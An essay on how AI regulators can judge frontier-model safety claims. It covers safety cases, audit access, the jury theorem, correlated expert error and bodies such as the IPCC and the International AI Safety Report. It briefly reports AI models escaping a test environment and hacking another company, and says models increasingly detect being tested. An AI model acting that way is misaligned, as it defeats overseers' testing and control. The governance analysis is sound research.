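# Deferring to expert consensus or judging independently when regulating AI safety claims

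## What regulators are asked to judge, and who can judge it

Governments have begun to regulate frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. People might use these models to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and the models might act in ways their developers cannot control. Much of the regulator's work is deciding whether to believe safety claims, which are claims by anyone that an AI system is acceptably safe or that it is dangerous.

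A regulator can judge an AI safety claim in two basic ways. Under a consensus-based design, it accepts what the field, its standards bodies or its assessment panels agree on. Under direct assessment, the regulator's own staff examine data, run tests and reach their own conclusion. Many real arrangements mix the two. Expert consensus means general agreement among a field's experts, based on accumulated evidence, which is stronger than a majority in a survey.

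Older industries have long required more than a manufacturer's word. Drug companies cannot certify their own products, and aircraft makers face independent testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors that companies choose. This is slightly overstated, since government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, though with the companies' permission.

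### One model, two accounts

Suppose a developer is about to release a frontier model. It tells the regulator that the model cannot give serious help to someone planning a catastrophic attack, and that its safeguards hold against people who try to get around them. Two of the developer's employees then write to the regulator, saying that the testers had too little time and never gave the model the tools a determined attacker would give it. An outside researcher, who has read only the developer's published summary, adds that the safeguard tests left out attack methods that worked on earlier models.

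In the European Union, the employees could use a confidential reporting channel. The European Commission opened it in August 2026, when its enforcement powers over AI developers began, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The developer has made two claims here, one about the model's ability to help and one about its safeguards, and they need different evidence. The safeguards hardly matter unless the model has the ability to help, in which case safety depends entirely on them. An ordinary test can fail to distinguish lack of ability from effective safeguards, because a model that refuses a question may or may not be able to answer it.

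The critics make yet another kind of claim. They say that nobody has shown the model can't help with an attack, but none of them claims that it can. If they are right, the developer's claim loses its support and the danger remains unknown. A critic who had gotten a workable attack plan out of the model would be making a much stronger claim, and a regulator that treats both claims as the same kind of warning will misjudge one of them.

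### What the evidence shows, and what to do about it

The regulator has to decide what the evidence shows, whether it is strong enough to act on, and what to do. People often treat these as one question.

Experts have special authority only on what the evidence shows. A specialist in model testing can judge whether the developer's tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one. A biologist or a security engineer can judge how much a given answer would help an attacker. Whether the evidence is strong enough to act on depends on the standard of proof, which depends on whether it is worse to hold back a harmless model for some months or to let a dangerous one through. Experts in testing have no better claim than legislators to decide that. The choice of response (delay, a retest, release to a few customers only) also involves law, cost and fairness. Experts can predict what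 each response would achieve, but that is again a judgment about facts.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give an example of how a developer might define unacceptable risk, as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Experts can try to estimate that chance, but they have no special knowledge of whether one in ten million is the right limit. Two experts might agree that the true figure is one in a million, ten times the limit, and still disagree about release because one thinks the limit is too strict.

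Nobody can measure a risk that small directly. If a system runs for *n* years without a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/*n*, so the system would have to run for about 30 million years under comparable conditions without one. Any estimate this low therefore has to come from an argument about how the system could fail, and experts can disagree about the assumptions in that argument.

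In the running example, testing specialists might all agree that the developer's tests had a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous ability. Even with that consensus, the regulator would still have to decide whether one in ten is too high. If the regulator asked the same specialists whether to release the model, their answer would mix their knowledge with their appetite for risk. Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks, which are part of what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls an evidence dilemma.

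### Safety cases

A developer can present its reassurance as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted the method after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to Buhl and colleagues, assurance had until then mostly meant following specific design rules, and critics thought this gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

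A safety case has four parts, which the running example can fill:

- The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer might offer the model online to anyone with a free account, with automatic monitoring for misuse. The case might allow for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer must write a new one.
- The objective is an outcome, such as keeping the yearly risk of catastrophe below a limit. "We ran the best available tests" is not an objective in this sense.
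- The argument connects evidence to objective. The developer's first claim is an "inability argument": the model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried, because it falls short of certain red lines in capability. Its claim about safeguards would need a separate argument.
- The evidence includes test reports, the work of outsiders who tried to break the safeguards, and forecasts of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities.

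Expert opinion plays a part even here, because in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues the developer consults experts to decide where the red lines lie. A regulator could repeat every test itself and still rely on those experts to know what a pass means.

A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. If the two employees are right about the tests, the inability argument fails and the developer has not made its case. If the law instead required the regulator to prove danger, the same correct criticism would not be enough to stop the release.

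The developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. Sometimes one regulator both reviews and decides. Separating those two roles helps keep findings about evidence apart from decisions about risk. Writing the argument down also lets the employees point to the exact step they dispute, where otherwise they could only say that the testing felt rushed.

Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. Critics think safety cases create false assurance because it is hard to write a good one or detect a bad one. This objection is especially strong for AI, where the methods are new and the reviewer usually knows less than the author.

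### What a check requires

A reviewer who wants to do more than read the argument needs access to the model, and the kind of access determines what they can learn. Most outside testers send the model prompts and read its replies, much as a customer does, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call black-box access in *Frontier AI Auditing*. If the safeguards are on, these testers learn little about the model's underlying ability. The US government's May 2026 testing agreements address this by letting developers supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

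The reviewer also needs the full test results, including the conditions of each test and the attempts that went badly. Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely show whether a developer softened or withheld a negative finding. In the running example, the employees may have seen the raw record, but the outside researcher has not. Until the regulator sees that record, it cannot tell whether the researcher has found a real gap or has only read an incomplete summary.

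In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, finance and medical software. Their rough first estimate was that a public body might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States. The EU's model-testing unit has had far fewer staff.

Developers want to launch, which leaves little time to assess a safety claim, and a finding can be out of date within days or weeks once the company changes a filter, connects a new tool or retrains the model. A correct finding can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that clear a company's flagship product while a riskier version runs elsewhere in the company.

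Four bodies recur in debates about who should do this work, and each lacks something that it needs:

- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and has had power to demand documents and model access since 2 August 2026. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people that summer and had struggled to get access to some models, according to The Next Web's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).
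- The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the British government's science and technology department, tests models before release but cannot compel a company to share one. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount.
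- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) sits inside NIST, the federal standards agency, and tests models under agreements with five developers, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* lists. By November 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. It had stopped publishing its research, and its $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
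- METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' safety arguments. Donations fund it, and it has not taken payment from developers for running evaluations, according to its founder, Barnes. It does depend on them for access.

### From the developer's word to the regulator's own tests

The available designs run from those in which the regulator does almost nothing itself to those in which it does almost everything.

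The least demanding option is to accept the developer's statement. The regulator files it, the model goes on sale, and the employees' letter matters only if it shows that the developer lied. American federal policy in late 2026 is close to this. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November, ABC News reported, the administration had not said how it would monitor them. California's SB 53 also lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The main argument for relying on developers is that they know their models best, but the regulator then learns only what they choose to tell it. After two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that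 "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

A regulator can instead accept the field's standards and ask whether the developer followed them. If the standard calls for two weeks of testing and the developer did two weeks, the model passes. The employees' disagreement is then with the committee that wrote the standard. This approach treats every company alike, and outsiders can see the rules. But the regulator also inherits any mistakes the field has made, and rules for a fast-moving technology go out of date. Frontier models also don't have many standards yet. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was still proposing to work out practices with industry that might later inform formal standards.

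An expert panel at least reads the critics' objections as well as the safety case, and the regulator adopts the panel's finding. If seven of nine members side with the developer and the panel reports only that the tests were adequate, the report leaves out the two who were not persuaded, and they may be the two who know most about testing. A panel that only reads documents also cannot discover what the model would have done in a test that nobody ran.

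An outside evaluator, an organisation that is neither developer nor regulator, can run that test. It could repeat the developer's work with the tools that the employees say were missing, and the regulator would accept the result. How far the result can be trusted depends on who chose the evaluator, who paid it and how much it was allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and at the highest it can rule out serious deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a regulator that accepts an evaluator's finding today must still take some of the developer's account on trust.

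In direct assessment, the regulator uses no intermediary. Its staff obtain the model with its safeguards off, run their own attacks, read the raw records and interview the two employees. American car regulation works somewhat like this, with government crash tests and published results. Direct assessment is the most expensive design, and it concentrates the risk of error in the regulator's testers. If they lack skill, or learned their methods from the developers they are checking, their formal independence will not help much.

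A regulator can use different designs for different parts of the job. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can take different steps. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave much of the rest to private firms under public oversight. Their nine cases show how industries with different risks divide the work, but the researchers did not measure whether these divisions succeed. In the running example, a regulator might let the field design the attack tests, have an evaluator run them, and judge for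 itself whether the employees' objection still holds given the results.

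## When agreement among experts is good evidence

Suppose the regulator in the running example asks nine testing specialists whether the developer's tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one. The regulator's own staff can't tell, so they want to rely on the panel. How far they can depends on how often each specialist is right and whether the specialists tend to be wrong on the same questions.

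### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result, his jury theorem, in 1785. It covers a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that the members are competent (each has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half) and independent (one member's mistake makes another's no more likely). Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

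If each of the nine specialists is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least five are right is about 90 per cent. This is the sum of C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 5 to 9, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* specialists out of nine. With 25 such specialists, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each specialist were right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of nine would be right about 27 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would do even worse.

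The regulator can learn more from the split of the votes than from the majority alone. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A specialist who is right 70 per cent of the time says "yes" in 70 per cent of cases when the claim is true and in 30 per cent when it is false. If the votes are independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each "no" divides them by the same number.

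| Votes for "yes" and "no" | Odds multiplied by | Probability of "yes", starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 6 and 3 | 13 | 93% |
| 7 and 2 | 69 | 98.6% |
| 8 and 1 | 377 | 99.7% |
| 9 and 0 | about 2,050 | 99.95% |

A five-to-four vote is no stronger evidence than one specialist's opinion, while a unanimous vote is close to proof. This mathematical case for trusting a consensus depends entirely on the two assumptions. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller doubts that it is clear when they hold in real cases, or even how to judge whether they do.

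A high rate of correct judgements does not by itself show that an expert is competent. If 95 in 100 sets of tests are adequate, a specialist who approves every set will be right 95 per cent of the time, but the approvals carry no information because the specialist would approve inadequate tests too. An expert's "yes" is evidence only if the expert is more likely to say it when the answer is yes than when it is no. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than those of novices, or even than chance. Such inaccuracy is probably a bigger problem for forecasts, such as how much attackers will get out of the model a year from now, than for reading a test record.

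### Correlated error

Now suppose that all nine specialists read the same summary of the tests and adopted its author's conclusion. Their nine votes then provide only as much evidence as one independent opinion. Unanimity multiplies the odds by 2.3 rather than 2,050, so a regulator that started from even odds should be 70 per cent confident, not the 99.95 per cent it might have assumed.

This is the extreme case of correlated error, experts' tendency to make the same mistakes because they share data, training, employers or assumptions. In AI, a few companies employ many of the specialists and control much of the data.

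The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second opinion adds anything. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both accept it. The factor by which their agreement should multiply the odds of H is

If two experts, X and Y, both accept a claim H, the strength of their agreement as evidence for H is the probability that both would accept H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would accept it if it were false. This ratio equals [P(X accepts H | H) / P(X accepts H | not H)] × [P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and H) / P(Y accepts H | X accepts H, and not H)]. The second factor measures how much evidence Y's acceptance adds once we know that X accepts H. If Y simply accepts whatever X accepts, that factor is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

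The first fraction is the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This includes someone who follows X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false.

Expert Y's agreement with expert X is further evidence if Y might have caught an error that X missed. Y could have run a separate experiment, or read X's reasons, looked for objections that X had not considered, and found that the argument withstood them. A specialist on a panel who looks for errors in a colleague's analysis and finds none therefore adds evidence that a specialist who signs it out of respect does not.

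A minority can therefore have the better evidence. Suppose seven specialists side with the developer because they all trust its summary, while two disagree after each running their own tests. If every source is right 70 per cent of the time, the summary multiplies the odds in the developer's favour by 2.3, however many specialists rely on it, and the two sets of tests multiply the odds against the developer by 2.3², or about 5.4. The regulator should lean towards the two. If all nine had worked independently, the same vote would have favoured the developer by 69 to 1.

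Most real groups fall between complete independence and complete copying. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a quantity, such as the chance that the tests would miss a dangerous ability. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

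*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 100 experts have an average correlation of *r* = 0.3, their average estimate is about as informative as that of 3.3 independent experts. Nine such experts are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, so the other 91 add very little. This effective number can't rise above 1/*r*, however many experts join. A regulator would therefore gain more from one specialist who uses different data and methods than from a thousand more of the same kind. The formula behind these figures is exact for averages of estimates but only a rough guide for votes. It is also hard to measure *r*, because doing so requires many past questions with known answers.

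Unanimity can be a warning. Nine independent specialists who are each right 70 per cent of the time would all be right in only about 4 per cent of cases. If such a panel keeps agreeing unanimously on hard questions, either the questions are easier than they seemed or the members are not independent.

### Judging experts without being one

A regulator also has to decide which experts to believe when they disagree. Goldman studied this problem for a "novice", someone who has no opinions in the field or doesn't trust them enough to use them. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might have, and the regulator could look for each of them:

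- **The experts' arguments.** The staff may be unable to check a technical premise, but they can see whether each side answers the other. If the two employees say that the testers lacked a tool and the developer produces a rerun with that tool, it has answered them. If it replies that its testers are very experienced, it hasn't. Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers may only show practice in debating.
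- **Agreement from other experts.** The staff could ask how many specialists side with the developer, and then how many of those reached their view independently.
- **Appraisals by other experts, including credentials.** A degree shows that established members of a field approved of someone's training, so it is another form of agreement and can carry the field's mistakes with it. A doctorate in machine learning also says little about whether its holder can judge a biological attack plan.
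- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, and those sponsored by drug companies 5 per cent. In the running example the developer gains from a release, the employees may be risking their jobs or pursuing a grievance, and the outside researcher may want attention. A bias that affects a whole field is harder to detect, because anyone the regulator might ask for a second opinion shares it.
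- **Past track records.** Goldman thinks this may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether the prediction was right. If the outside researcher said before an earlier release that a certain attack would defeat the safeguards, and it did, the staff can give credit for that without understanding the attack.

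Track records help much less when experts disagree about catastrophes, because such rare events will seldom show which expert was right. The regulator can check the experts' records only on smaller questions and must then assume that skill on those carries over to claims about catastrophe.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that a citizen with a high-school education and web access can judge whom to trust on a subject like climate change. The citizen needs to assess the scientists' expertise, their honesty and what she calls their epistemic responsibility, meaning their willingness to answer evidence and arguments against their views.

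Anderson ranks expertise in eight steps, from laypersons to the leaders of a field, and gives much more weight to people who publish research in the field. This works well for climate science but could mislead a regulator about frontier models, because the two employees may know the tests better than any professor even if they have published nothing. The signs of dishonesty she lists include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents' arguments.

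Anderson's test of responsibility may be the most useful one here. She describes someone who denies evolution and claims there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier hasn't addressed the evidence. Anderson also counts it against experts if they refuse to share data without good reason. The developer may have a good reason to publish only a summary, since full details could help attackers, but that doesn't justify withholding the record from a regulator that can keep it confidential. The critics have to meet the same standard. If the developer produces logs showing that it tested the attack methods the researcher thought were missing, and the researcher keeps repeating the charge, the regulator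 should trust the researcher less.

Anderson recommends checking for a consensus in reviews of the published research, well-designed surveys of trustworthy experts and reports by leading scientific bodies. Laypeople should accept a consensus once it is established, even if a few scientists dissent, and should suspend judgement until then. A regulator can also suspend judgement, but it can't avoid a decision, because the model will either be on sale or not in the meantime. If there is no consensus, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof.

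### What else can produce agreement

The most serious argument against deference is that experts can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. From the mid-1950s, doctors and researchers agreed for about thirty years that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, but the cause was usually a bacterium. In 1984 Barry Marshall, a scientist who believed this, infected himself with the bacterium and took antibiotics to cure himself. He and his colleague Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

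Miller traces the mistake to several causes that happened to favor the same conclusion. An influential 1954 paper by a prominent scientist seemed to refute the bacterial theory, whose supporters had much lower standing. Accepted physiology made it seem unlikely that bacteria could live in the stomach. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory under which one course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids. Miller uses the case to argue against the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who thinks many different biases are very unlikely to lead a large and varied group to the same conclusion.

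Experts may also pretend to agree. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. The report hid major disagreements among them about safe doses. The historian John Beatty, whose account Miller follows, found that the geneticists feared physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and that they believed the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. A regulator that relied on their signatures would have mistaken a decision to present a united front for agreement.

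Miller concludes that agreement is a reason to believe something only when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- The experts must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. If one panel member takes "adequate tests" to mean tests that match industry practice, and another takes it to mean tests that would catch a determined attacker's methods, their two votes do not support a single claim.
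- Different kinds of evidence must appear to point the same way, with no contrary evidence ignored or suppressed. For the developer's first claim, these might be tests with the safeguards removed, trials that measure how much the model helps real people with a dangerous task, and an examination of the model's internals. Nine reviews of one test report are still one kind of evidence.
- The group must be socially diverse. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. Someone then discovers that tobacco companies helped to fund all of them. The evidence looks the same as before, but knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. The regulator would want to find the same conclusion among specialists with different employers, funders and disciplines.

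None of this requires unanimity, since a few dissenters are normal even when the majority is right. Miller calculates that if each of 100 people is 95 per cent likely to accept a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is only about 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. If a consensus fails the conditions, the claim may still be true, but the agreement gives it no additional support, so the regulator has to look at the reasons for the claim.

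### Whether the regulator's own view should count

The best argument for deference is that a regulator that overrules experts usually knows less than they do. Suppose that an expert panel is right 90 per cent of the time, the regulator's staff are right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 per cent of cases, and the panel will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements (27 of every 34).

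The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used this reasoning to argue against a compromise in which people make up their own minds and then give the authority's view some extra weight. The extra weight helps only when it leads them to follow the authority, because they are wrong as often as before in the cases where they still overrule it.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) applies Raz's idea to belief. On her view, an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the matter instead of being added to them. This is justified when the person conscientiously judges that believing the authority is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out alone. To support this, she has used experiments in which a green light comes on 75 per cent of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People try to match the pattern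 by guessing green 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

Another philosopher, Arnon Keren, objected that a person who disagrees with an authority can also withhold judgement, which at least avoids a false belief. Zagzebski replied that the authority has this option too, so people still do best to believe what it believes and withhold judgement when it does. Her reply works for a regulator only if the expert panel can answer "we don't know", because a panel that must vote yes or no will hide its uncertainty.

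In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) argues that Zagzebski's view leaves people with no defence against a bad authority. A member of a cult may conscientiously judge that its leader is the best guide to the truth, and everything the cult has taught will support that judgement. If the leader's word replaces all other reasons, the member has no way to detect a falsehood. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can destroy someone's authority. For example, a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour will stop trusting the doctor. But Lackey points out that the patient recognises the order as outrageous only by comparing it with other knowledge, which is the weighing Zagzebski wanted to exclude. *Preemptive Authority*, a paper about this objection, also finds Zagzebski's answer unsuccessful. Hexsel defends a narrower version of her view, in which a layperson may rationally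 disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

Lackey also denies that Raz's argument requires anyone to discard reasons. A person could keep their other reasons but let the authority's word always outweigh them, and would be right just as often. They would do better still by following the authority except when they knew it was wrong. Suppose the regulator's staff find a log the panel never saw, showing that a test planned for two weeks ran for two days. The panel's approval multiplies the odds that the tests were adequate by 9. If such a log is 20 times as likely to exist when tests are inadequate as when they are adequate, the approval and the log together favor inadequate testing by about 2.2 to 1. A regulator that had let the panel's finding replace its other reasons would have ignored the log.

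Exceptions can be abused, though. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa argues that people who suspect themselves of bias have good reason to take advice and stop deliberating, because the same bias can distort their further thinking. A regulator under pressure to approve a popular product may easily persuade itself that the panel has made a mistake. It could guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence would justify overruling the panel, such as a document the panel had not seen.

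Deference also makes it harder to recover when trust breaks down. Lackey observes that someone who has relied entirely on an authority has had no reason to gather other evidence, and so has very little left after rejecting the authority. A regulator that discovered after five years that its panel had been unreliable might have no test data of its own and no staff who could produce any.

Lackey would treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh, much as a jury weighs expert witnesses. An adviser must be able to explain their advice when questioned. She describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, based only on a competent colleague's brief word. The diagnosis is correct, but the specialist hasn't seen the scans and couldn't explain the diagnosis if the patient asked. A panel member who has only a colleague's word that the tests were adequate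 is in the same position. Lackey's model suits a regulator better than Zagzebski's because it lets the regulator consider new evidence. But Raz's argument shows that a regulator with less expertise than its panel should seldom overrule it on technical questions unless the regulator has evidence that the panel lacked.

### Checks that do not require mastering the science

The simplest check is to ask each expert what they examined. One may have read the raw test records, another the developer's summary, and a third may have relied on the second expert's opinion. The staff can then list the separate sources behind the panel's view without needing to understand them. If nine experts name the same report, their agreement adds little to the evidence in that report.

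The regulator can also ask for each expert's judgement in writing before the panel meets. This keeps the experts from influencing one another's first opinions, though it can't remove influences they already share. The panel should still meet afterwards. Miller criticises Goldman's emphasis on independence because discussion often improves a group's conclusions, and because large groups can divide up work that no member could do alone. With opinions from before and after the meeting, the regulator can see who changed their mind and ask whether an argument or a colleague's seniority persuaded them.

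Track records are scarce in a new field, but a regulator can start building them. It could ask the developer and its critics for dated predictions about things anyone can check later, such as whether outside testers will get past a particular safeguard within thirty days. It could also give testers a set of models, some of which have a hidden ability that the regulator already knows about, and count how many each tester finds. The results would show how competent the testers are at that task and whether different testers miss the same models, which would be direct evidence of correlated error. The regulator might have to hire someone with the technical skill to build such a set, and success at finding planted abilities may not carry over to ones that arise by themselves.

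Finally, the staff can ask who paid each expert and who could have suppressed an unwelcome finding, and they can send each side's main objections to the other for a written answer. These checks help a regulator choose among the opinions it has, but they can't reveal a danger nobody looked for. If all nine specialists have read only the developer's summary, the regulator will learn more by giving one of them the raw records and the missing tools than by asking a tenth specialist to read the summary.

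## How consensus about AI risk forms and how it is measured

A regulator that wants to rely on an expert consensus first has to find out whether one exists. In an old field, it can look in a textbook. Research on frontier models is too new for that, so somebody has to collect the studies, compare them and ask experts what they agree on.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, divides the process of reaching consensus into three stages. Researchers first generate evidence through experiments, tests and simulations. Reviewers then synthesise it by selecting the credible findings and presenting them in a form policymakers can use. Finally, experts debate what is still in dispute until they can state what they agree on. Bommasani argues that the AI field has many ways of generating evidence and a few of synthesising it, but no established way of forming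 a consensus.

Even the first stage has gaps. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet researchers knew very little about what people use AI models for. The missing third stage already causes legal problems. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed which tools qualify. In the running example, the developer and the two employees could each find respectable researchers who support their idea of an adequate test.

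Bommasani wants NeurIPS to fill the gap with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with audience surveys before and after. The obvious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some have predicted that AI will displace all human labour by 2027, while others think it is an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. For example, AI experts broadly agree that the risk of releasing a model openly should be measured as the risk it adds to what people could already do without it, though they disagree about how large that added risk is. This is convincing for test methods, but a regulator also needs to know what the results mean, and agreement on that may come much later.

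### How the IPCC reaches agreement

Most proposals for building expert consensus on AI risk borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. Its authors assess published work rather than doing new research for the panel, and governments take part at set stages.

Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau of scientists chooses authors from the nominees for their expertise, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. They settle disputes by discussion and do not vote. Outside experts review the first full draft, and experts and governments review the second. The authors must answer every comment, and separate review editors check that they have. For the physical-science report of 2021,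 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 comments.

Governments then review the summary for policymakers line by line. They can change the wording, but Bommasani notes that the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Taking part in the review gives governments a stake in the result, and they are not supposed to reopen the approved findings in later climate negotiations. But an assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

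IPCC authors express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. They rate confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement among experts. An IPCC author would describe the view of the panel of nine testing specialists, who had all read the same summary, as "high agreement" on "limited evidence", and could not assign it the highest level of confidence.

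If the authors still disagree after discussion, the report can describe the competing interpretations. Governments that object to a passage during approval can ask the IPCC to record their view.

A known weakness of the procedure is that seeking consensus favours expected outcomes with numbers attached, because experts can agree on those, and may leave out or play down the extremes. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism, which the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues raised in 2007, using sea level rise as an example. That year's IPCC report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the IPCC judged that the published research gave no basis for a figure. The report disclosed this omission, but a reader who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been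 wrong. The weakness matters even more for AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

### Two scientific bodies for AI

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, which came out that February. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The writing team has more than 30 members, and over 100 experts contributed.

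Outside specialists review early drafts of the report. The combined draft then goes to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept. Governments cannot veto any of the text, but the report lacks the political force of an IPCC summary because no government has endorsed what it says.

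The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures* asks the report's writers to state where expert consensus exists, and where and why experts disagree. A companion page, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, allows the report to note dissenting views if differences persist.

Bommasani, who is in the writing group, calls the series the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy. He does not count it as a way of forming consensus, because the writers look for agreement that already exists. They also accept sources that have not been peer reviewed if they judge them original, influential and open about methods. This lets them use very recent results, including developers' own, but readers have to trust the writers' selection.

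The series comes out roughly once a year. Between editions, the team published two shorter updates, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. The 2026 edition covers fewer subjects than the first edition, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability.

Two of its findings bear directly on safety claims. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release has also become less reliable, since models more often detect that they are being tested. A regulator could use these findings to question the developer in the running example about its methods, but not to determine whether the developer's own model is dangerous.

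The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit, covering the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members can have the same nationality. Members must disclose any interests that could bias them, and a few work for technology companies. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and the panel does not recommend policies.

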